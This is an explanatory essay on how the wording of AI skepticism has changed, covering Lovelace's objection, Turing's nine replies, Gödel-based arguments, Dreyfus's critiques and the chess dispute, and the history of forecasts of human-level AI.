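# How the vocabulary of AI skepticism has changed over the decades

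## What counts as doubt about AI, and why might its wording change?

AI skepticism is doubt about whether advanced artificial intelligence is possible, near, truly intelligent or as valuable as its promoters claim. A skeptic may hold one of these doubts and reject the others. Such doubt is older than the field itself. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote, in her notes on Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, counts the remark as an early doubt about machines of today's kind. Since then critics have said that thinking machines are impossible or very far off, that their intelligence is not real, that they only match patterns, and that they do not deserve the money and trust people give them. Each of these claims became common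 at a different time. Critics may have changed their wording because machines had changed, or because the older phrases had become associated with people they did not want to be linked to.

### AI, human-level AI and AI winter

The term "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, when the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) lists raising research funds among the reasons for the new name. The historian Thomas Haigh calls it a brand "invented to win funding" in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). Haigh writes that in practice the field tried to program tasks that people could do and computers could not. By that description, a task stops being one of the field's aims once a program performs it. This is one cause of the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling an ability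 intelligent once a machine has it. Today "artificial intelligence" covers almost any system that does work for which people use intelligence. Most recent argument concerns large language models, programs that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to answer, reason and act.

Human-level AI has several definitions, and forecasts of when it will arrive depend on which one is used. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence". Another group estimated the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together. The combined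 forecast gave even odds by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations, and Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses a narrower test, AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, and reports a median date of 2030 from a group of forecasters with fairly short timelines. A person could call human-level AI close in one sense and distant in another without changing their mind.

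An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and credibility for AI research. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the transcript of a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, contains an early account of the idea. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, described a worst case in which the American military's computing program collapses, Japan's government gives up on its own, every startup fails, and money for anything connected with AI disappears. In that case, he said, "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." He thought this unlikely but said that some people already called it the "AI Winter".

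Most accounts date one AI winter to the mid-1970s and another to the late 1980s. Historians agree on the later one. In another column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh traces it to a bubble in expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules, and says the slump that followed lasted two decades. Haigh disputes the earlier one. The main American society for AI researchers at the time, a special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the worst years of that winter. The cuts of the 1970s fell on a few elite laboratories, whose members later gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs. Membership figures cannot show that grants held up elsewhere, but they do rule out a general departure from the field.

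### Five kinds of claim

Skeptics' statements fall into five kinds:

- The impossibility claim: no machine, or no machine of a given kind, can ever think or do a given task. "A computer will never write a good novel."
- The long-timeline claim: human-level AI is possible but decades or centuries away. "It will come, but our grandchildren will not see it."
- The not-real claim: the machine performs the task but without real intelligence, thought or understanding. "It translates the letter perfectly and understands none of it."
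- The nothing-but claim: the system is only some simple mechanism. "It is just autocomplete."
- The worth claim: AI is oversold, harmful or a poor use of money and trust, whatever it can do. "It works, and we would still be better off spending the money on teachers."

Different evidence would refute each of these claims. A single working machine refutes the claim that no machine can do a task. A long timeline is wrong if the machine arrives early. People who make the not-real claim already accept that the machine performs well, so better performance alone cannot settle it. A nothing-but claim can be right about the mechanism and still mislead. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that these models predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) and objects only to treating that as a complete account, because further training changes what a model predicts, and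 a model connected to tools can use its predictions to choose actions. The worth claim depends on costs, harms and benefits, so a machine could pass every test of ability without refuting it.

Impossibility claims also vary in scope. The mathematician Roger Penrose argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorems that no ordinary computer can match human reasoning. Other critics say only that current types of system will fall short. Guerzhoy sorts such arguments by the obstacle they name. According to these arguments, the task is beyond any computer, computable but far too slow to be practical, impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, too complex for the model to represent, or not a matter of computation at all. A surprising number are claims about learning from data, even when they sound like claims about computers in general. Someone who says that language models will never reason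 may therefore still expect another kind of machine to do so within ten years.

These kinds of doubt are logically independent, except that nobody can consistently say both that machines will never have an ability and that they will have it in two centuries. Whether a kind of AI can exist, when it will exist, what goes on inside it, how it works and whether it does good are separate questions. One person can think human-level AI possible, distant, not really intelligent and harmful. Another can think it impossible and still consider AI dangerous, as the computer scientist Peter Denning does. *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, the publisher's announcement of Denning's 2026 book *Turing's Mistake*, presents an argument that much human skill is tacit, that nobody can encode it for a machine, and that language models manipulate words without understanding them. Denning still expects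 networks of automated machines to cause severe problems for people.

Attempts to divide skeptics into two camps run into this independence. In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton separated people who think AI is real and dangerous from people who think it is fake and bad. Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education and calls himself a skeptic, replied in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* with about nine groups. They include:

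- cognitive scientists who doubt that larger language models will reach general intelligence, though many of them think other methods could;
- scholars around the researcher Timnit Gebru, who regard AI as powerful and for that reason dangerous;
- the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who like many uses of AI and object to overselling;
- journalists who think that the whole business is worthless.

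Only the journalists come close to Newton's "fake" camp. Riley based this map on personal acquaintance and did not count anyone, so it shows that the combinations exist but not how common each one is.

### The main phrases

The decades below are approximate. They mark when a phrase became common in published arguments, which may be long after someone first used it. For example, Lovelace's remark is from 1843, but few people had reason to repeat it before there were computers.

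| Phrase | Common from | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| "It can only do what we tell it to do" | 1950s | Impossibility |
| "Computers will never have common sense" | 1970s | Impossibility |
| "It simulates understanding but has none" | 1980s | Not-real |
| "AI promises too much" | 1980s | Worth |
| "It is just brute force" (of chess programs) | 1990s | Nothing-but |
| "Not for decades, perhaps centuries" | 2000s | Long-timeline |
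| "It is just pattern matching" | 2010s | Nothing-but |
| "Stochastic parrot" | 2020s | Nothing-but, often with not-real |
| "Snake oil", "slop", "bubble" | 2020s | Worth |

Old phrases remain in use alongside new ones. Denning's 2026 book makes an impossibility claim. In November 2026, *QOTD* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), a quotation-of-the-day column on the news site TechRadar, reprinted an older line by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that deep learning has given us machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence". LessWrong's *AGI skepticism*, a reference page on a forum about reasoning and AI risk, still opens with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's long-timeline claim that human-level AI "might happen someday" but probably not within a couple of centuries. New phrases can also express old doubts. *The AI Con* (Bender and Hanna, 2025) makes a worth claim when it attacks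 bogus claims and asks who profits from them, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was already complaining in 1972 of daily reports that computers would soon take over people's jobs.

Some writers see the history of the AI debate as a cycle, others as a sequence. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, finds that dramatic success, philosophical criticism and unexpected difficulty have returned about every thirty years since 1958. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a New Atlantis review of a skeptical 2021 book, observes that each generation has had its prophets of human-level AI and its skeptics. Three rounds are little evidence for a thirty-year cycle, and Chauvet chose which critics to compare. But the recurrence is strong enough to show that the phrases did not simply replace one another in turn. Instead, their relative frequency changed, which a striking quotation from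 1972 or 2026 cannot establish.

### Four explanations for a change in wording

Suppose that impossibility claims become rarer and not-real claims more common. At least four things could have caused it.

Critics may have responded to new evidence about machines. If so, doubt should weaken after successes and strengthen after failures, one task at a time. A machine's win at chess should weaken doubts about chess but not about translation. The same people should also change their minds. Forecasts offer a small example of movement in both directions. Grace and colleagues found that the forecast date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a year that included the launch of ChatGPT. But 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey had later forecast dates in the more recent surveys.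 The year between the 2022 and 2023 surveys also brought two widely publicized open letters on AI safety, so the jump alone doesn't show whether forecasters were responding to new machines or to a new mood.

Critics who name a new barrier each time AI passes the last one are harder to interpret. In *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that current language models already have general intelligence. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, explains that they compare AI with individual humans, none of whom is expert at everything. The comment calls hypotheses that retreat before each success "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". Since critics should drop a refuted claim, showing that they are dogmatic also requires evidence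 that they are just as confident about the next barrier as they were about the last.

The wording of doubt may also change because people come to understand better what a task requires, even without a new machine. Such doubt should appear first among practitioners, follow attempts to build something or a theoretical result, and become more specific over time. At the 1984 panel, the Yale researcher Roger Schank recalled that a colleague had warned him ten years earlier against promising too much. Schank had answered that ten years would be enough. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the panel. The work had instead uncovered more and more reasons why the problems were hard. According to Haigh, mathematical results had a similar effect in the 1970s, when researchers found that many central AI problems were NP-complete or worse, which means that no known method solves every case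 in a reasonable time as the problems grow. Better understanding can also lower estimates of what a task requires, as when people conclude that chess never needed general intelligence. If such a revision is honest, it should apply to tasks that machines have not yet mastered as well as to those they have just mastered.

If social norms, meaning what a group rewards or punishes people for saying, drive changes in wording, the wording should follow funding and group membership more closely than results. It should shift abruptly when money or leadership changes, and people should say one thing in public and another in an anonymous survey. Pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group misjudge what the others believe, would widen that difference. McDermott's story of researchers hurriedly renaming their projects is a pure case of social norms, since nobody in it has learned anything new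 about machines. Group differences among people with similar evidence are a weaker sign. In the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with one from North America, although all of them published at the same leading venues. Norms could explain that, but so could different readings of the question.

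The best test of whether wording follows funding or evidence is a case where funding changed for reasons unrelated to results. In 1973, Haigh writes, the US Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without direct military relevance, because the Vietnam War had made legislators wary of military influence in universities. The law put financial pressure on the leading AI laboratories. If wording follows funding, public doubt should have grown after 1973 even without new failures, whereas the law should have made no difference if wording follows evidence.

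Finally, the speakers may have changed. In that case, newcomers bring the vocabulary of their professions, so the overall mix of phrases shifts even though earlier speakers go on saying much the same thing. The 1984 panel consisted of computer scientists, a science reporter and an official of the Pentagon's research agency. Riley's list forty years later includes linguists, schoolteachers, a fiction writer and labor journalists. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes skepticism as a collective but unorganized reaction to many different claims about technology. This suggests that teachers and writers joined in because the claims had reached classrooms and publishing. Holding the group fixed can reveal a change of speakers. Grace and colleagues did a version of this when they expanded their survey from two publication venues in 2022 to six in 2023. Researchers from the new venues gave answers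 similar to those from the old ones, so the wider sample does not explain the thirteen-year jump.

### What the sources can bear

Most of the evidence comes from texts published in English by academics or journalists. Published texts show what people thought fit to say better than what they privately believed, so social norms are the hardest of the four explanations to check. English texts also miss debates elsewhere, and the survey difference between researchers educated in Asia and in North America suggests that those debates may run differently. Histories of the field rely on the memories of people at a few laboratories, as Haigh found for the 1970s. Several of the skeptics' best-known lines reach us through their opponents or publicists, who had reasons to choose the boldest ones.

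Another difficulty with counting words is that the same word can support opposite claims. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), called AI an "alien intelligence" to explain why it does not think or reason as humans do. Denning, arguing that machines will never reach human-level intelligence, wrote that humans and machines are aliens to each other. Chen and colleagues accept that machine intelligence may be alien but hold that it is still general intelligence. A program that counted "alien" would group all three together. It would also count Pearl's sentence as new every time a columnist reprinted it.

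## Why did early critics say that machines could not think?

Lovelace's remark that Babbage's engine could not originate anything became an argument against thinking machines only about a century after she wrote it. She made the remark in 1843, in her notes to a memoir on the Analytical Engine, a machine Babbage never finished. She thought highly of the design, insisting that it could handle algebraic symbols as well as numbers and setting out the operations by which it would compute the Bernoulli numbers. But she also warned against exaggerating the engine's powers, and the remark was part of that warning. People tend to overrate something new, she wrote, and then to undervalue it once they find that they expected too much. The engine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought it could follow a piece of analysis but not anticipate a truth that nobody had worked out,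 and that only experience with a working engine would satisfy everyone about how far it could follow analysis.

The physicist Douglas Hartree revived Lovelace's remark in 1949. He objected to newspapers calling computers "electronic brains", arguing that designers and operators do all the thinking beforehand and the machine follows their instructions exactly. Gonçalves quotes this argument in *Can machines think?*, a history of the debates behind Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. Hartree then found that Lovelace had made the same point, but he applied it only to the machines that engineers had built or planned by then. He wrote that whether anyone could build a machine that learned was "a stimulating and exciting question".

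Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at the University of Manchester, made a much broader claim in *The mind of mechanical man*, a lecture to the Royal College of Surgeons on June 9, 1949. He would agree that "machine equals brain" only when a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto because of "thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. No mechanism, he said, could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused. He said that one of the neurophysiologist Grey Walter's electromechanical tortoises might convince a credulous human, but that a real tortoise would soon find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate", because hormones and emotion shape how animals and people behave. Observers could check whether a machine had written a sonnet but not whether it had done so out of feeling, so no demonstration could meet Jefferson's demand. In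 a 1960 postscript, he described the lecture as a protest against jumping to conclusions.

Turing, then working on the Manchester computer, told The Times that he did not think "you can even draw the line about sonnets". He added that a machine's sonnet would be better appreciated by another machine. His copy of the lecture is in the Turing Digital Archive (*AMT/B/44*). According to Gonçalves, he marked two passages in pencil: the demand for a sonnet, and an account of Descartes's proposal to tell people from machines by talking to them.

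Gonçalves argues that the critics even influenced which test Turing chose. Turing had used chess to illustrate machine intelligence for years, and he did so again at a Manchester seminar in October 1949. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was unimpressed because the rules of chess can be specified, so a machine can follow them. Within a few months, Turing had replaced chess with conversation, including an oral examination on a sonnet. If Gonçalves is right, Polanyi discounted chess before any machine played it well, so this was not an example of the AI effect.

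### Turing's nine objections

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and tries to work out which is which, and a machine takes the place of one of them. He expected that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He then answered nine objections.

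1. Theological: thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to animals or machines. Turing replied that this limits God's power, since God could give a soul to an elephant, or to a machine, if he saw fit.
2. "Heads in the sand": thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so let us hope that they are impossible. Turing thought that people who feel this way need consolation more than refutation.
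3. Mathematical: Gödel's theorem and related results show that every computer must fail on some questions. Turing replied that nobody had proved human minds free of such limits, and that a person who catches out one machine has not beaten all possible machines.
4. Consciousness: a machine that writes sonnets without feeling does not think. Strictly applied, Turing answered, this standard would stop anyone from knowing that other people think. We adopt a "polite convention" that everyone does, and a machine that could defend its sonnet line by line under questioning would deserve the same courtesy.
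5. Various disabilities: a machine will never be kind, have a sense of humor, learn from experience, use words properly, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing replied that people were generalizing from the machines they had seen, most of which had very little storage and a single purpose.
6. Lovelace's objection: a machine can never do anything really new or take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him often, because nobody sees all the consequences of a set of facts at once.
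7. Continuity of the nervous system: nerves vary smoothly, while a digital computer moves in steps. Turing replied that a computer could still give the right sort of answers. Asked for the value of pi, for example, it could choose at random among values near 3.14, as an imprecise continuous machine would.
8. Informality of behavior: nobody can write rules for every situation, so people are not machines. Turing separated rules that a person consciously follows from natural laws that govern a person's body. A lack of the former does not show a lack of the latter.
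9. Extrasensory perception: a telepath could guess hidden cards better than a computer could. Turing considered the evidence for telepathy overwhelming and proposed a "telepathy-proof room".

None of these replies shows that a machine will ever think, and Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, but he showed that his opponents had not proved that machines cannot think. While discussing the fifth objection, he described something close to the AI effect. If you tell critics how a machine could do one of the things on their list, he wrote, they are not much impressed, because any method must be mechanical and they find mechanical methods "rather base". Later critics expressed the same reaction in nothing-but claims.

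Turing's fuller answer to Lovelace was a machine that learns. He suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. The teacher of such a machine would often know little about what was going on inside it, which makes it strange to say that the machine does only what we know how to order. Halpern rejects this in *No Ghost in the Machine* and regards Lovelace's sentence as the last word on computers, because someone has supplied the algorithm for whatever a computer does. The disagreement depends on what "know how to order" covers. The programmer of a learning machine knows the learning procedure but not what the machine will have learned. Lovelace was writing about an engine that would run a prepared sequence of operation cards, so she had little reason to distinguish between the two.

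Turing also predicted that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion will ..." that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. That had not happened by 2000. Far more people speak this way in 2026, but they can still expect to be contradicted.

### Doubt as a result of fear

Turing used the "heads in the sand" objection mainly to explain why people doubted that machines could think. He wrote that few people state it openly, but that it affects most of those who think about the subject. In his view, people like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and they feel safest if that superiority cannot be lost. He expected the feeling to be strong among intellectuals, who value thinking more than other people do.

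Turing offered no evidence for this explanation, but Gonçalves quotes earlier remarks by two of Turing's opponents that give it some support. Jefferson warned that the idea of thinking machines suited "political dogmas inimical to man's happiness" and eroded religious beliefs that supported good conduct. Hartree told an interviewer in 1946 that the fashion for decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism". But Hartree, who used the stronger language, also left open the possibility of machines that learn, so he was probably not reasoning from dread alone.

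Fear is also a poor predictor of doubt, because it can lead people to believe that machines could think. In a feature for Fortune, Burck (1964) traced the old fear of being overwhelmed by our own devices from the sorcerer's apprentice to Frankenstein, and thought that computers were making it more real. People can say they dread the consequences of a machine without denying that it is possible, as the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum later did. Believers had motives too. Turing's friend and student Robin Gandy recalled that Turing wrote the 1950 paper partly as "propaganda" and read passages aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. A motive on either side is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

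### Arguments from Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas used mathematical logic to argue that machines cannot think. His argument starts from the fact that any machine that proves statements of arithmetic by fixed rules corresponds to a formal system, F. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial, then F cannot prove G, and since that is what G states, G is true. A person can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, but the machine cannot prove it, so the person is not that machine. The same reasoning works against any other proposed machine, and Lucas concluded that no machine can fully represent a mind.

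The standard reply is that the person has proved only "if F is consistent, then G", which F can also prove. To assert G itself, the person must know that F is consistent. We have good reason to believe this of a small textbook system, but nobody knows it of a system complicated enough to describe everything a human mathematician would accept, and human beliefs often contradict each other. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley pointed out in 1962 that people face similar sentences, such as "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but if he does not, everyone else can see that it is true.

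Both the argument and part of the reply predate Lucas's paper. At the 1949 Manchester seminar, Polanyi used Gödel's theorem to argue that people can solve problems that machines cannot. According to the notes of the discussion, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the mathematician Max Newman replied that a definite rule produces the unprovable sentences, so a machine can produce them too. Polanyi later credited Turing with showing that a machine could keep asserting such sentences as new axioms indefinitely. Each new axiom creates a larger system with an unprovable sentence of its own, so neither the machine nor the person ever finishes.

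Penrose revived Lucas's argument in 1989 in *The Emperor's New Mind* and added a physical hypothesis. If human understanding is not computation, he reasoned, the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate, and he looked for it in the collapse of quantum states. Other scientists objected that quantum states in the brain would break down too quickly to affect the firing of neurons. That objection applies only to the physical hypothesis. If the reply to Lucas is right, however, the logical argument gives no reason to suppose that the brain uses such a process.

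Even if the Gödel argument is correct, it rules out very little that anyone would notice. It concerns one question for each machine, constructed from the machine's own description. A computer that could not answer that question could still hold a conversation, run a company or prove most of the theorems that mathematicians care about.

### Taube and Dreyfus on explicit rules

Other critics based their arguments on what computers of the 1960s did. Mortimer Taube, an American librarian and pioneer of information retrieval, published *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* in 1961. He argued that computers carry out formal operations on symbols, whereas translation and learning involve meaning, which nobody had reduced to formal operations. He concluded that projects to mechanize translation and learning lacked a scientific basis. His argument depends on the assumption that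 a machine needs a formal theory of meaning before it can translate.

Hubert Dreyfus came to the subject as a young philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), when his students told him that computers had made the theories of knowledge he was teaching obsolete (Brey, 2001). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) complained that earlier philosophers had skipped the modest question of how far anyone could program a digital computer to do what children and some animals do, such as playing games, solving simple problems, reading sentences and recognizing patterns. Some had debated whether a perfect robot would be conscious, and others had declared love and moral choice to be beyond any machine, but neither group had specified what kind of machine it meant.

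In each of these areas, Dreyfus found that researchers had run into unexpected difficulties, usually after an impressive start. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and had mainly learned how complicated syntax and meaning are. A leading researcher had praised a geometry program for discovering a new proof about isosceles triangles, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, around the year 300.

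Dreyfus blamed the stagnation on three human abilities that he thought programs lacked: using things at the edge of attention, separating the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. As an example, he cited a chess player whom researchers had asked to think aloud. The player began, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended," and then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out". Players consider fewer than a hundred positions before a move, so he thought it impossible that this one had found the undefended rook by checking every piece. He also did not believe that the player had searched unconsciously, because if such a search were fast and accurate, the player would have had no reason to switch to slow conscious counting just after noticing the rook.

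Dreyfus's argument is a good one about how people play chess, but it applies to computers only if a machine has to play as people do. His practical reason for thinking so was that the number of possible continuations grows too quickly for any computer to examine them all. Faster computers and better ways of discarding bad moves weakened that reason but did not affect his account of how people play. Turing had already answered the more general form of the argument by distinguishing rules that people follow from laws that describe their behavior.

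Dreyfus expanded the paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972 and revised it in 1979. His target gradually narrowed. In 1965 he wrote that major progress in some areas would need "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the brain was the only prototype. By 1988 researchers had returned to neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections among many simple units. That year, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, he and his brother Stuart contrasted the attempt to build a mind out of symbols with the attempt to model the brain. They were sympathetic to the second approach but doubted that a network without a human body and human needs would generalize as people do. In the introduction to the 1992 third edition of his book, Dreyfus conceded that nobody had proved rule-based AI impossible but maintained that it had reached a dead end.

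### Three meanings of "cannot"

These critics all said that machines could not think, but they meant three different things.

Some critics meant that no machine would ever think. Jefferson's "no mechanism could feel" and Lucas's conclusion are both claims of this kind. Lucas protected his by defining "machine" to exclude anything people might one day build that was complicated enough to escape his argument.

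Others, including Taube and Dreyfus, meant that no digital computer following explicit rules will think. Dreyfus did not object to the idea that an artificial device could think if it worked like a brain. Penrose's position was similar, but he excluded every possible computation, including programs that learn, and allowed only for devices that use physics no computer can simulate.

Other critics meant only that no program had been able to think so far. Hartree said this explicitly. Lovelace was describing one engine, although later readers treated her sentence as a rule about all computers. Much of Dreyfus's 1965 paper also surveys what existing programs did badly.

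Critics used the word "cannot" for different claims, and both sides took advantage of that. A working program does not refute the claim that explicit rules are the wrong method, and it may even support that claim if it learned its skill from examples. Yet supporters of AI could treat each success as a defeat for critics in general, and critics could replace a narrow claim that had failed with a broader one that nobody could test. The title *What Computers Can't Do* did not make clear which claim Dreyfus was making.

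### Dreyfus and the chess program

The best-known dispute over an impossibility claim was about chess. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that "still no chess program can play even amateur chess." He noted that the program Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960.

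That sentence is in the present tense and describes the state of the field without predicting anything. The description was harsh, since a few pages earlier Dreyfus had quoted Newell, Shaw and Simon's judgment that an IBM program played two "passable amateur games" in 1957. But even they rated the existing programs as mediocre.

In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack VI, a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack" (1967) annotated* preserves the game. AI researchers soon took to saying that Dreyfus had claimed no computer would ever play decent chess, and that a computer had then beaten him. Dreyfus insisted that he had only described the programs of 1965. In January 1968 Seymour Papert of MIT drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter called "Liars?" on Dreyfus's accusations against Simon and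 a planned appendix on chess. A reviewer of Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books thought that he admitted the defeat "a trifle gracelessly", and found his story of the ten-year-old even less interesting than the defeat.

Dreyfus was right that his sentence was not a prediction, but his theory did contain one. According to Chauvet's summary, the final part of the 1965 paper sorted intelligent activities into four classes and put chess and go in a class where Dreyfus expected real progress only from a different type of computer. Mac Hack's win over a weak player was little evidence against that view. IBM's Deep Blue provided much more when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because it was a digital computer that relied mainly on enormous amounts of counting out. Because AI researchers had attacked Dreyfus for a prediction he had not made, he could defend himself without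 discussing the one in his theory.

Halpern responded differently to Deep Blue, concluding that the computer "does not play chess at all" because it does not have to concentrate, remember or endure long hours at the board. Halpern argues that what the computer does is not really chess, rather than that a machine could never play it.

### How the checkable claims have fared

Several early critics named a task that outsiders could check. The table also includes two abilities from Turing's list of things people said machines would never do.

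| Task | Who doubted it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a sonnet and answer questions about it | Jefferson, 1949 | Language models do both. There is no agreed test of whether they feel anything. |
| Learn from experience, use words properly | Critics whom Turing answered in 1950 | Machines do both. |
| Translate ordinary text well without human help | Taube, 1961; Dreyfus, 1965 | Machines do this routinely, with programs that learned from examples. |
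| Play chess at the highest level | Dreyfus, 1965, by implication | A computer beat the world champion in 1997. |
| Settle every question of the kind used in Gödel's theorem | Lucas, 1961; Penrose, 1989 | No machine can. Nobody has shown that a person can. |

Machines have done every task in the table that consists of ordinary performance. The remaining claims concern either feeling or a theorem that may limit people as well. Dreyfus was half right about translation. As he had warned, researchers did not succeed by writing down rules of meaning, but the programs that did succeed run on digital computers, which he had thought would not be enough.

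The critics did better on dates than the optimists. None of Simon's forecasts for 1967 came true on time, and the one about chess was thirty years late. Turing's forecast, that interrogators would mistake a machine for a human 30% of the time by about 2000, was late too. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran five-minute, three-person versions of his game, and interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had been told to adopt a persona. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) had already declared the test passed in its title. But the game has always meant different things to different people. John McCarthy and Claude Shannon called it a "strong criterion" in 1956, and Marvin Minsky called it "a joke, sort of" in 2013, so passing it has not made doubters give up the claim that machine thinking is not real.

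### Do the same arguments return every thirty years?

Chauvet bases the first round of his thirty-year cycle on Dreyfus, who had already written in 1965 that AI showed "a recurrent pattern" of early success and sudden difficulty. According to Chauvet, philosophers object in each round that the programs lack context, common sense or a grasp of what matters. The first round followed Newell, Shaw and Simon's theorem-proving program and the perceptron, an early neural network. The second came in 1988, after neural networks returned and symbolic programs survived the Lighthill report's criticism of the field in the 1970s. The third began around 2018, after the successes of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

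Dreyfus gave the talk behind his first critique in August 1964 and published the critique in December 1965. Chauvet dates it to 1958. With the later dates, the gap before the second round is about 23 years, so the dates fit less neatly than Chauvet suggests.

The critics of 1988 also disagreed with one another. The Dreyfus brothers defended the spirit of neural networks against researchers who wanted to build minds out of symbols. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, whom Chauvet puts in the same round of criticism, attacked neural networks because they believed that thinking requires symbols. Criticism recurred after successes, but its content depended on which kind of program had succeeded and which kind the critic preferred.

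Some of the recurrence also comes from people who took part in more than one round. Dreyfus took part in the first two, and Hector Levesque in the second and third. In 1988 Levesque asked how people can tell at once whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase, although they have never seen one try and cannot be remembering the answer. Thirty years later he still thought that AI had made little progress on this kind of knowledge. Language models now answer the crocodile question easily, so making his argument in a fourth round will require a harder example.

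## When did "never" become "not for decades"?

Many of the people who built AI programs but doubted the field's promises disputed its promoters' timelines without arguing that thinking machines were impossible. In 1972, the year Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do*, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists, and most of them expected human-level machines to take fifty years or longer. So "not for decades" was already a common view among researchers while philosophers were still arguing about "never".

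### The forecasts that skeptics were answering

People who say AI is far off are usually responding to someone who said it was near. In the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, McCarthy and his colleagues wrote that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examine the workshop in detail as one of five predictions in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. In 1965, before his 1957 forecasts had come due, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a person can do. In 1967 Minsky expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, though he later said that the magazine had misquoted him.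 In *What Was Artificial Intelligence?*, the communication scholar Jansen (2022) writes that AI's delivery date is indefinite, "although almost always described as near".

When 1985 came and machines could not do all human work, Simon's critics could fairly conclude that progress was slower than he had predicted, but not that the goal was out of reach. Failed forecasts therefore gave more support to skeptics who said "later" than to those who said "never".

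By the 2000s skeptics commonly said that human-level AI was "decades away" or, like Hofstadter, centuries away. The best-known remark of this kind came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who said in 2015 that he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Ng was answering people who feared AI, whereas skeptics of the 1960s had called it distant to answer people who promised it.

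The Mars comparison contains no date, so listeners could take it to mean fifty years or five hundred. It also implies that nobody can usefully prepare yet, which does not follow from distance alone. A problem fifty years away is urgent if preparing for it takes fifty years.

### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

According to an old joke, AI is always about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on 257 predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organization concerned with risks from AI, had collected from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year with even odds in a probability forecast, or the median expert's answer in a poll.

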